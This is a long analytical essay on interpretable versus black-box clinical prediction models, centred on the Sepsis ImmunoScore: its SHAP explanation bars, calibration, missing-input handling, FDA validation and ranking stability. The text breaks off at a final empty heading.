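Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that black-box models, even with explanations, should not be used for high-stakes decisions when a readable model would do as well. She first argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

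This criticism applies better to LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler formula, than to SHAP. Exact SHAP values for a forest are not approximations, but they leave out information, such as how two features interact. Rudin would answer that such outputs are useful but should be called "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Rudin also argues that people need to combine a score with facts the model doesn't have. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. It doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. Similarly, a physician who learns that a feverish patient takes drugs that suppress the immune system needs to know whether the score already accounts for them. A list of the model's inputs would show this, but only a readable formula would show how much the drugs affect the score.

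Rudin's most discussed claim is that readable models are usually as accurate as unreadable ones when the data are arranged in meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from a Florida county. Rudin suspects that this is common because limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If that set of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a readable one.

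Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. For the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the company could meet this requirement by publishing the AUROC of an additive model built from the same 22 inputs.

She acknowledges that readable models take more work. Finding the best whole-number points for a score is a hard computational problem, and many organisations lack people who can do it. Companies also have less to sell when anyone can copy the formula.

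### How much accuracy does readability cost?

Much of the older evidence supports Rudin. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu et al., 2025) cites a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons on tabular clinical data. On average, machine learning had no advantage in AUROC over logistic regression. The analysis provides little evidence about calibration because 56 of the 71 studies did not report it.

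Newer studies compare black boxes with readable models that are better than earlier ones. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) predicted death within a year of a heart transplant in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*. They trained their models on transplants from 2000 to 2016 and tested them on those from 2020 to 2022, which was a harder test than a random split because practice had changed. The table also includes the Scottish study of falls by Yan and colleagues, which reports a C-index instead of an AUROC.

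| Study | What the models predict | Best readable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues | Death from pneumonia | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Caruana and colleagues | Readmission within 30 days | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Pigot and colleagues | Death within a year of a heart transplant | 0.647 | 0.646 |
| Yan and colleagues | First fall or related injury | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Ganjkhanloo and colleagues | High or low risk of falling in hospital | 0.91 | 0.94 |

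The differences in performance between simple and complex models are small, and either type can perform better. Yang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models*, also found that simple models performed about as well as complex ones at predicting heart attacks and strokes in 9,635 people with type 2 diabetes.

The hospital falls study has the largest gap, but its result is hard to interpret. Only 0.92% of hospital stays included a fall, so Ganjkhanloo and colleagues labelled most patients by how many intensive precautions they had received, such as bed alarms. Nurses base those precautions partly on the existing score. The models were therefore learning to predict what nurses do, and XGBoost, the opaque model, may have been better at that. Reweighting the points while keeping the score's form raised its AUROC from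 0.86 to 0.90, and adding other data from the records raised it to 0.91.

Rudin's rule has exceptions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and concludes that the black box with explanations was the better choice. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together. For X-rays and free text, no points score performs as well as a black box. But sepsis models like the ImmunoScore mostly use vital signs and blood results, and using a black box for such data needs justification.

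### Using a black box to design a readable model

An opaque model can also help developers build a readable one. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (Yan and Tsaftaris, November 2026) is a new version of the Scottish falls study. It covers 220,341 people aged 50 or over, of whom 3.85% had a fall or related injury within a year. Yan and Tsaftaris trained a forest only to help design a Cox model, which makes the predictions. They used the forest's SHAP values to decide which features to drop, which needed curves, and which needed interactions.

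| | Ordinary Cox model | SHAP-guided Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting from 59 features** | | |
| C-index | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Parameters | 73 | 70 |
| Calibration slope | 0.961 | 0.962 |
| **Starting from all 409 features** | | |
| C-index | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Parameters | 423 | 129 |
| Calibration slope | 0.846 | 0.952 |

A gain of 0.004 means that the model correctly orders about 4 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients, a difference no clinician would notice. The result for 409 features is more impressive because the guided model needed less than a third of the parameters and its calibration slope was much closer to the ideal value of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Still, 129 parameters are a lot to read, and the smaller guided model came within 0.003 of the same C-index with 70 parameters.

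Clinicians should not treat the interactions in either version of the study as discoveries about why people fall. The earlier version, which followed different patients over a longer period, recommended 221 interactions. The new version has four, all involving age.

Pigot and colleagues convert black-box models into *nomograms*, charts on which the user looks up points for each value and adds them. Their software measures how the original model responds to each feature and each pair of features, then keeps the responses that help predict real patients' outcomes. A random forest with 22 inputs became a chart with 14 single-feature terms and 8 pairs. All five charts kept at least 90% of the original models' advantage over random guessing, the target set in advance. When the charts were cut to 5 to 11 terms, only two of the five still met that target.

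Building readable models may also be getting easier. HospiMedica's *AI Framework Helps Clinicians Create Trustworthy Risk Prediction Tools* (2026) describes a system from the University of California, San Francisco, in which AI agents search medical notes for possible predictors and clinicians accept or reject them. It produced a five-factor model for head injuries in children that was more accurate than those from commonly used approaches. Teams needed three or four rounds of feedback and less than eight hours. If that holds up elsewhere, the effort involved will be a much weaker reason not to build readable models.

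### Too many curves, and curves that overlap

A readable formula can still be too long to read in practice. The most accurate readable model of heart transplants had 42 terms, 20 of which combined two variables. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. For a model of that size, they suggest showing each patient's largest contributions in order. This ranking would look much like a list of SHAP values. Its numbers would be the model's actual terms, but the clinician would still see only a handful of them.

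One patient in the study had a 93% predicted risk of readmission. The top four terms were the number of inpatient stays ever and in the past 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they added 1.11 to the log-odds, which tripled the odds of readmission. All four reflect the patient's frequent hospital stays, but a clinician could mistake them for four separate reasons.

When features overlap like this, a model can divide their shared contribution to the prediction in more than one way. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the curves of the other features. A readable curve, like a ranking, therefore describes a marker's role in one model rather than the marker itself.

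### Equally accurate models that disagree

Rudin's argument relies on there being many good models of the same data, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn medicine from one readable model, because another model may be equally accurate but process the same data in a substantially different way (D'Amour, *Revisiting Rashomon*, 2021). For example, *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) plots several models of the same Covid-19 data, each with its own risk curve.

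*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes having many equally good models as an advantage, since developers can pick the one that makes the most sense to experts. It also notes that noisy data tend to produce more such models. Predicting death after a heart transplant seems to be one of these noisy cases, since every model scored about 0.65 or lower. That may be why readable models did so well there, but it also means another team could publish an equally accurate chart with different curves.

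When experts choose the model that looks most sensible, they tend to choose one that agrees with what they already believe. This is a reasonable way to avoid another rule like the asthma one, but it means the model's agreement with medical opinion is not evidence that the opinion is right.

### Do people use readable models better?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the formula, which in the two-feature version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a starting value. Others saw only the predicted price. For ordinary apartments, every version of the model gave the same prediction.

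In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even the people who saw no formula. Although the short formula helped people understand the model, those who saw it followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). On average, people would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

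The experiment also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though the formula made the mistake easy to find: the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and more typical US prices.

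Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual layout, and their last two experiments fit that explanation. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, seeing the formula no longer made people worse at catching the error. In the final experiment, with 800 people, those who saw the formula did worse again, but a message pointing out the unusual layout largely removed the difference.

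The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and physicians know far more about patients than most people know about Manhattan property. But a physician in a busy emergency department also has little attention to spare, and a model is most likely to be wrong about unusual patients.

The asthma case does not contradict these results, because the people who caught that error had a different task. They were reviewing a model before anyone used it, with doctors present and time to debate one strange rule. Readable models have a good record in that setting, but it is much less certain whether they also help during patient care. Pigot and colleagues have put their 20 transplant charts online for anyone to try, but they have not yet tested whether the charts change what a clinical team decides.

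## What does the Sepsis ImmunoScore show clinicians, and how was it tested?

The Sepsis ImmunoScore has no readable formula, so clinicians who want to know what its bars mean have to rely on what Prenosis and the FDA have published. The most detailed document is the FDA's decision summary for application DEN230036, which Innolitics reproduces. The summary describes the random forest model, the result screen and the tests that Prenosis submitted.

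### From 22 measurements to one score

A clinician orders the ImmunoScore much like a laboratory test, for an adult who needs a blood culture because of suspected sepsis. It returns a single result and does not run in the background as an alarm. The FDA's list of limitations excludes using it to track a patient's response to treatment.

The 22 inputs are age, six vital signs and 15 blood results. Twelve are required, and if any of the twelve is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result". The required tests include procalcitonin and CRP, which hospitals do not routinely measure, so someone may have to order them specially.

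According to Bhargava and colleagues, the software uses the most recent blood result from the past 24 hours but the most alarming reading of each vital sign from the past six hours, such as the highest respiratory rate and the lowest blood pressure. The inputs can therefore combine a respiratory rate and a blood pressure measured hours apart.

The forest has 1,000 trees. Each was trained on a different random sample of the 2,366 training patients, with only eight randomly selected inputs available at each branch. This makes the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel out when the software averages their estimates. The software then adjusts the average with a logistic curve (Platt calibration), which should turn it into a probability. The final score runs from 0 to 100.

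Bhargava and colleagues left treatments and subjective judgements out of the ImmunoScore because these vary between hospitals and clinicians. The score therefore avoids the double counting in the earlier example of an antibiotic order.

The bars show SHAP values, measured against the average score of the training patients. Bhargava and colleagues used the interventional version of SHAP, and the software estimates each value from 100 random rounds. It reuses the same random numbers, so the same record always gives the same bars, but this does not make the estimates more accurate. If an input's contribution varied from round to round with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 rounds would typically be off by about 1 point. An error that size would hardly matter for a 20-point bar, but it could swap two inputs near the bottom of the list.

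### The result screen

The decision summary includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92, in the very high risk category. The screen lists seven inputs under "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis", starting with a respiratory rate of 63 breaths per minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77 and a procalcitonin level of 5.47 ng/ml. It lists platelets, creatinine, age and white blood cell count under "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis", and albumin separately as unavailable. It does not list the other ten inputs.

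Red bars mark inputs that raised the score and green bars mark inputs that lowered it, with longer bars for larger contributions. The columns beside the bars show each measurement and when it was taken, but not how many points it contributed. In the sample display, the respiratory rate was taken more than four hours before the blood pressure. A clinician who notices this can check whether the patient is still breathing that fast.

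The sample screen does not show the baseline either, and the bars are hard to interpret without it. The baseline is probably about 32, because 32% of the training patients had sepsis and Platt calibration brings the average score close to that figure. If so, the bars for the patient with a score of 92 add up to about 60 points, and every patient in the low and medium categories, which end at 30.6, scores below the baseline. For a patient with a score of 25, the green bars would outweigh the red ones, even though the device interprets that score as "Sepsis possible". This would mean only that the patient scored below the average for a group in which almost a third had sepsis.

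### How well the score sorts patients

Prenosis validated the score with stored data and blood samples from three hospitals in Boston, Chicago and Royal Oak, Michigan. The decision summary describes 746 patients, but its main results cover 698, the same number that Bhargava and colleagues report. Three physicians reviewed each patient's records without seeing the score and decided by majority whether the patient had sepsis within 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.81, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.76 to 0.86, was entirely above the target of 0.75.

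| Category | Score | Device's interpretation | Patients | Had sepsis | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 12.2 | Sepsis unlikely | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0.0% |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | Sepsis possible | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 1.9% |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | Sepsis likely | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 8.7% |
| Very high | 87.2 and over | Sepsis very likely | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 18.2% |

The categories separate patients well. The low category may be the most useful, since it covers a third of the patients and only 3% of that group had sepsis. None of the seven septic patients in this category died, although one went to intensive care within a day.

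The interpretations are less convincing. The high category is labeled "sepsis likely", but 175 of its 276 patients (63%) did not have sepsis. "Sepsis more likely than average" would describe it better.

Of the three hospitals, only the one in Boston, with 356 of the 698 patients, was entirely new to the developers. The FDA describes all three as independent of the sites that Prenosis used for training and tuning, but its table of tuning sites includes Chicago and Royal Oak. Those two hospitals supplied 180 of the 366 patients Prenosis used to decide whether the model needed more training. This influences the model much less than training on those hospitals' patients would, and it may not have changed the AUROC.

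Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it when the score became available, so the score was partly detecting sepsis rather than predicting it. Bhargava and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for recognising these patients and 0.76 for identifying the 52 who developed sepsis later. The score placed 13 of those 52, a quarter, in the low or medium category. One likely reason for the difference in AUROC is that the inputs include platelets, bilirubin and creatinine, which doctors also use to measure the organ damage that defines sepsis. Once that damage has started, the inputs already contain some of the evidence for the diagnosis.

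The newest and largest study found a similar overall result. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) tested the unchanged model on 6,027 patients at seven hospitals. Watson and several co-authors work for Prenosis. The model's AUROC for sepsis was 0.82 overall and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across hospitals. Procalcitonin alone reached 0.70. SOFA and NEWS, two point-based scores that clinicians can add up themselves, reached 0.72 and 0.69.

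Those comparisons are a good reason to use the ImmunoScore instead of an older score, but they don't show that the model needs to be opaque, because SOFA and NEWS use fewer and different measurements. Rudin's milder rule would require a fairer comparison.

### A score of 50 is not a 50% risk

The score is not calibrated to the probability of sepsis, despite the Platt calibration. The FDA warns that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, and that a score of 50 corresponds to a probability below 50%. The decision summary splits the four categories into eight narrower bands, which make the mismatch easier to see.

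| Score | Share of patients | Observed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6.1 | 17% | 1% |
| 6.1 to 12.2 | 17% | 5% |
| 12.2 to 20.4 | 11% | 8% |
| 20.4 to 30.6 | 11% | 18% |
| 30.6 to 49.9 | 13% | 28% |
| 49.9 to 67.1 | 13% | 41% |
| 67.1 to 87.2 | 14% | 42% |
| 87.2 to 100 | 5% | 70% |

Patients who scored between 67 and 87 had sepsis about as often as those who scored between 50 and 67. The rate rose to 70% in the top band, but that band had only 33 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 84%.

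The bars divide up the score, so their points aren't percentage points of risk either. If the baseline is 32, the bars for a patient with a score of 77 add up to 45 points. But 42% of patients in the same score band had sepsis, compared with 22% of all validation patients, a difference of 20 percentage points. At this score, a clinician who reads a 10-point bar as 10 percentage points of extra risk will overestimate the extra risk by a factor of about two, on average. The factor differs at other scores, so no simple correction works for every patient.

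Part of the cause may be a difference in how sepsis cases were counted. According to Bhargava and colleagues, a computer applied the definition of sepsis to the training patients' records, whereas physicians judged the validation patients. The FDA notes that a computer can overcount cases. The validation hospitals may also have had fewer cases for other reasons. A hospital would normally fix such a mismatch by recalibrating the model on its own patients, but the FDA's authorisation does not allow that for the ImmunoScore.

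Even people close to the product describe the score as a probability. Watson and colleagues call it a "sepsis risk probability" and use it as one when they estimate the benefit of acting on the score. That may be more reasonable for their patients, since a computer also identified the sepsis cases there and found sepsis in 35%, close to the training figure. But a physician who orders the test does not know which of these populations the hospital's patients resemble. The decision summary tells users not to read the score as a probability, but elsewhere says that a positive SHAP value means the feature increased "the estimated probability of Sepsis-3", the current definition of sepsis.

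### When measurements are missing

Ten of the inputs are optional: age, lactate, albumin, bilirubin, sodium, potassium, chloride, carbon dioxide and the counts of two types of white blood cell. When one is missing, a separate forest estimates it from the patient's other measurements (imputation). In the FDA's analysis of missing inputs, roughly 70% of about 1,000 patients lacked at least one.

Higher categories still meant higher risk when inputs were missing, but the same category did not always mean the same risk. In the high category, 48% of patients with complete data had sepsis, compared with 39% of those missing one or two inputs and 24% of those missing three or more. Clinicians probably order fewer tests for patients who look less ill, so missing results may themselves be a sign of lower risk. The screen lists the missing inputs, but clinicians would need to know these figures to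 use that information.

In a harsher test on the 305 patients with complete data, Prenosis also deleted all ten optional inputs, had the software estimate them, and compared the new categories with the original ones.

| | All inputs measured | Ten optional inputs estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients in the low category | 2 | 8 |
| Septic patients in the medium category | 12 | 26 |
| Septic patients in the high category | 66 | 50 |
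| Septic patients in the very high category | 10 | 6 |

Of the 305 patients, 222 stayed in the same category, 76 moved down and 7 moved up. Six of those who moved down went from high to low. Most of the errors were therefore in the more dangerous direction, and the share of septic patients in the low or medium category rose from 16% to 38%.

The FDA concluded that the score met the study's criteria even in this extreme case. One criterion was that the confidence intervals for the medium and very high categories should not overlap. In the table for this test they do overlap (24% to 47% for medium, 26% to 88% for very high), so the table does not support the FDA's conclusion. Only ten patients were left in the very high category, so the overlap may reflect the small sample more than a failure of the model. The scenario is also unrealistic, since no patient in the data lacked more than seven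 inputs.

Estimated inputs also complicate the explanation. The forest uses an estimated albumin level in the same way as a measured one, and Bhargava and colleagues' plot of SHAP values shows estimated inputs in grey. Since the estimate comes from the patient's other results, any contribution attributed to albumin comes from those results too. On the sample screen, albumin appears only in the list of unavailable parameters, so a clinician looking at the two ranked lists would not see that it had affected the score.

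### What the bars are supposed to mean

The decision summary states that the bars are "only intended to explain the risk score calculation" for a particular patient. They do not indicate a parameter's clinical or biological significance, or how much importance a clinician should give it when making a judgement. The FDA adds that an abnormal result can have a small bar because other inputs contributed more.

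The headings on the screen are hard to reconcile with this. "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" sounds like a statement about the patient's illness. "Measurements that raised this score" would be accurate and nearly as short. A link labeled "How does it work and what does it mean?" leads to advice on interpretation, but a physician in a hurry may read only the heading.

Press coverage has turned a description of how the software calculated a score into a forecast about the disease. MedTech Dive reported that the tool displays a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and ranks all 22 parameters by how much they contributed to "the increased risk for that patient". Dark Daily's *FDA Grants Marketing Authorization to First Ever AI-Powered SaMD Diagnostic Tool* (2024), which cites MedTech Dive, instead gives every parameter its own number from 1 to 100 and says these numbers help doctors determine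 which parameters "will likely contribute most" to the patient's risk of developing sepsis.

Prenosis has encouraged this reading. In *See Sepsis Differently*, a company blog post republished by Health IT Answers, a Prenosis employee says the score "validates" that the parameters driving a patient's risk differ from person to person. The score can't validate that, because almost any model, including one that predicts badly, will produce different bars for patients with different measurements. Bhargava and colleagues go further and write that the software identifies patient assessments that are "causally related to sepsis". Their study tested how well the score predicts sepsis, which cannot establish cause, and experts had chosen the inputs before the forest was trained on patient data.

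Chicago Innovation's *Prenosis*, a short profile of the company, accurately refers to how each biomarker contributes to a patient's "risk score". Watson and colleagues are also accurate in describing the display as showing the data that weighed most heavily in calculating the score. They state that the clinical interpretability of the SHAP values has been "separately validated", but their study did not test it. It is also unclear what such a validation would show, because "interpretability" could mean that clinicians read the bars correctly or only that the bars agree with medical opinion.

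### Thirty clinicians and a screenshot

The FDA required some evidence that people could read the screen. Prenosis ran a human factors study with 15 nurses, 5 physicians, 5 physician assistants and 5 nurse practitioners. All worked in acute care, and none had used the product before.

Each participant had a training session. At least 24 hours later, they joined a video call, looked at a still image of the result screen and answered questions about it. They could consult the user manual throughout. Some took part from a working clinical area, and some used their phones. The questions covered nine areas, including when the hospital collected each measurement, how to interpret the score and category, and what to do if there was no result. Two others were whether users understood the SHAP values shown by the bars and whether they found those values useful in assessing the risk of sepsis.

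The decision summary reports that all 30 participants scored above the 90% pass mark, which is decent evidence that trained clinicians can navigate the screen. The group was also large enough to reveal common mistakes, since an error that one in ten users would make had a 96% chance of appearing at least once.

The study is much weaker evidence about how many clinicians understand the bars. Even if all 30 participants answered every SHAP question correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would extend down to about 88%, so as many as one in eight trained users might answer incorrectly. The lower limit would be 78% for the 15 nurses alone and 48% for the five physicians. The study would have needed 36 participants, all answering correctly, to raise the lower limit above its pass mark of 90%.

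The summary does not give the wording of the questions, so we can't tell how much understanding they tested. A user could answer "Which parameter raised the score most?" just by finding the longest red bar. "Does this bar mean that procalcitonin is causing the patient's illness?" would test whether the user had understood the FDA's disclaimer. The question about usefulness has no correct answer, so a high mark on it would show only that people liked the display. The FDA's list marks four of the nine areas as critical, but neither of the two about SHAP values.

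The conditions were also easier than those on a night shift, because the participants had recently been trained, had the manual beside them and were not responsible for a patient. Their only task was to answer questions about the screen, so the test was unlikely to detect the kind of distraction that the apartment-price experiments suggested.

In its classification order, the FDA (2024) lists over-reliance and misinterpretation among the risks of this type of device, and human factors testing among the ways to reduce them. But the tasks in the summary do not include recognising a wrong score. Prenosis could have shown participants the screen and the rest of the record for a suitable case, such as one of the seven septic patients in the low category, and asked what they would do next. It could also have shown the bars to some participants and only the score to others, to find out whether the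 explanation made the mistake easier or harder to catch.

The validation study also did not involve any treatment decisions. Prenosis calculated the scores from stored data, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the effect on clinical decision-making. A registry entry copied by Syfrah (2026) describes a company-sponsored study that aims to follow 5,000 patients until December 2027 and record outcomes such as time to antibiotics and length of stay. The study will observe the product in use, but the entry does not mention a group whose clinicians see the score without the bars.

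## Does a repeatable ranking have to be a correct one?

A nurse who counts a patient's breaths twice may get 22 and then 25, and a laboratory that tests the same blood twice will report slightly different levels of procalcitonin. If errors of that size changed the order of the bars on the ImmunoScore's screen, clinicians could learn little from the bars. Prenosis therefore gave the FDA a test of how stable they are.

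### 200 noisy copies of each patient

Prenosis made 200 copies of each validation patient's record and added random errors to the measurements in every copy. The limits on these errors came from US laboratory regulations or published research, and were 10% for procalcitonin, 30% for CRP, 4 breaths per minute for respiratory rate and 1°C for temperature. Prenosis then recalculated the SHAP values for each copy.

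Prenosis measured the agreement between copies with the intraclass correlation (ICC), calculated separately for each feature. In its simplest form,

ICC = σ²(patients) / (σ²(patients) + σ²(noise))

where σ²(patients) is the variance of the feature's SHAP value between patients, and σ²(noise) is its variance between copies of the same patient. An ICC of 1 means that the copies of each patient agree perfectly. An ICC of 0.75 means that a quarter of all the variation is noise. Fuller versions add a term to the denominator for errors that shift every patient's result in the same direction, but purely random errors make that term almost zero.

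The target was an ICC above 0.90 for the ten features with the largest total contributions and above 0.75 for the other twelve, with none below 0.50. The lower end of each 95% confidence interval had to exceed the target, which is stricter than requiring only the estimate to exceed it. According to the decision summary reproduced by Innolitics, every feature met its target except temperature, which fell below 0.75. Innolitics' own table shows that temperature stayed above 0.50.

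The FDA attributes the temperature result to the large errors used in the simulation, which is plausible. An error of 1°C can turn a normal reading into a fever, and a faithful explanation *should* change when the model receives a very different input. The simulation lists no error for age, so age's bar could move only because other inputs had changed. That made the 0.90 target easier to meet for age than for the other nine leading features.

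The decision summary concludes that the SHAP values are "adequately reproducible and correct". The test supports "reproducible", at least for errors of this kind, but provides no evidence for "correct". Suppose a programming mistake had swapped the platelet and procalcitonin labels on the display. Both features are among the leading ten, so both would still pass with an ICC above 0.90, and the bars would still add up to the right score. Every patient's display would be wrong in the same way each time, which an ICC cannot detect.

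### Steady values, unsteady order

An ICC compares one feature's values across patients, whereas a ranking compares different features within one patient. The comparison across patients can be very steady even when the ranking is not.

Suppose a feature's SHAP values vary between patients with a standard deviation of 5 points, and measurement errors add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The ICC is 25 / (25 + 2.25) = 0.92, which passes the stricter target. Suppose also that one patient's true values on two such features are 6 and 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the noise in the difference between the two bars has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12 points. The true difference is 1 point, so the display shows the two features in the wrong order 32% of the time.

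| True difference between two bars | Chance that the display reverses them |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 32% |
| 2 points | 17% |
| 3 points | 8% |
| 4 points | 3% |

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested the same formula on 1,325 pairs of features, with noise from retraining instead of measurement error. The formula was accurate when the true difference was at least half the standard deviation of the noise, but predicted too many reversals when it was smaller. In the 1-point example the difference is 0.47 standard deviations, just below that threshold, so 32% may be somewhat high.

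The example's numbers are invented, but the noise is probably realistic for a patient in the middle of the scale. In a separate simulation of measurement error, ImmunoScores near 40 typically had a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with 1 point for scores near 90. The bars add up to the score minus a fixed baseline, so their total varies as much as the score does. If all 22 bars varied equally and independently, each would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for a score near 40. Padmanabhan and colleagues also warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. The ICC pools these patients with those at the ends of the scale, whose scores hardly change.

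The ICC also depends on how much the patients vary. With the same noise, a group whose SHAP values had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5 would have an ICC of 0.64. The feature would then fail both targets, even though each patient's bar would be just as steady.

Even in the global ranking, the top features are close. In the FDA's table, the SHAP values summed over all patients are 26.8 for procalcitonin, 26.1 for respiratory rate and 24.6 for platelets. Procalcitonin leads respiratory rate by about a tenth of a point per patient on the 100-point scale. In Bhargava and colleagues' global ranking for the same model, systolic blood pressure is third instead of platelets. It is safer to conclude from these figures that procalcitonin and respiratory rate both contribute a lot than that procalcitonin comes first.

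### What happens when the model changes

The test varied only the measurements. It held four other things fixed:

- the trained forest
- the reference data that SHAP compares each patient with
- the explanation method
- the random seed of the 100-round approximation.

A physician using the product won't see the bars change for any of these reasons, because the FDA authorised a locked model. These reasons matter when the company updates the software, or when someone treats the ranking as a finding about sepsis and not just about one random forest.

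Refitting a model can change its ranking drastically. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained neural networks on random resamples of the same patients. In one of their datasets, the Framingham heart study (4,434 participants, six features), diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one network but ranked at the bottom in some of the others. The two pressures usually rise and fall together and increase with age, so a network can probably do without either of them.

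Matijevic and Yau also developed a training method that makes predictions steadier, and compared the SHAP values of a network trained this way with those of an ordinary network. In data on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients, the two networks had similar AUROCs, but the rank correlation between their SHAP values was only 0.53. The correlation was 0.92 in the Framingham data and 0.86 in a dataset of heart attack patients. Their abstract gives slightly higher figures for these two datasets and omits the 0.53.

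Caraker and colleagues separated the effect of retraining from the effect of new reference data. They used a public breast cancer dataset with 569 patients and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if the two features swapped order in more than 10% of comparisons.

| Model | What changed | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Random seed, training patients and explained patients | 37% |
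| Boosted trees | Random seed only | 23% |
| Neural network | Retraining | 87% |
| Neural network | Reference sample of 50 patients | 11% |
| Neural network | Reference sample of 200 patients | 4% |

The order of two features was least stable when they were highly correlated and similarly important. For example, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time in the boosted trees. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important than the other.

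Caraker and colleagues also prove that no ranking method can avoid this problem completely. As the earlier CRP example showed, two equally accurate models can have opposite rankings for procalcitonin and CRP. A ranking that stays the same whichever model retraining produces must therefore be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the two biomarkers as tied. When such pairs of models exist, a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once.

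They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting a tie if the order is still uncertain. In simulated data, this reduced reversals to below 1%. In the breast cancer data, the order of perimeter and area still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models. The flips stopped at 50 models, but the experiment had only 50, so every average of 50 used the same models and was identical. Averaging is a sensible way to study which markers tend to be useful. It is less suitable for a bedside display, which should explain the one model the hospital runs.

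A random forest like the ImmunoScore may be less vulnerable than boosted trees. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so whichever of two related markers is used first can be assigned most of the importance. A forest trains its trees separately, and Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the importance evens out between related markers as the number of trees grows. With 1,000 trees, CRP and procalcitonin should each get a fairly similar share from one refit to the next if they carry the same information. But their bars would be nearly equal, so even small changes in those shares could easily reverse their order.

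### New reference patients, new random numbers

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, kept the model fixed and changed only the patients that SHAP used for comparison. Using records from 44,918 intensive care admissions, they trained a neural network to predict death, then drew 100 samples of comparison patients at each sample size. To compare the rankings, they divided each one into quarters. One score measured whether the quarters contained the same features, and the other whether neighbouring features stayed next to each other in the same order. On both scores, 1 means perfect agreement.

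| | 100 reference patients | 1,000 reference patients |
|---|---|---|
| Same features in each quarter | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Same neighbours, all quarters | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Same neighbours, top quarter | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Same neighbours, second quarter | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Same neighbours, bottom quarter | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The features mostly stayed in the same quarter of the ranking, but their exact order often changed, especially in the middle. The neighbour score is a fourth root, which raises low values, so even one surviving pair in a quarter gives a score of about 0.67 or more. An average of 0.27 therefore means that at least six in ten comparisons preserved no neighbouring pair. The official SHAP documentation suggested 100 reference patients at the time.

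The mix of patients in the reference group also affects the ranking. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compared a reference group in which 8.8% of patients had the outcome with one in which half did. The middle of the ranking shifted again, while the most and least important features, including age and oxygen saturation, stayed roughly where they were. On this evidence, a clinician can place some trust in which few features top a global ranking, but should not read much into the difference between eighth and eleventh place.

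Random numbers alone can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that running LIME twice on the same model with different seeds gave rankings with a correlation of 0.944, so the order was similar but not identical. Prenosis reuses one seed, which prevents this visible variation but does not remove the approximation error.

### When explanation methods disagree

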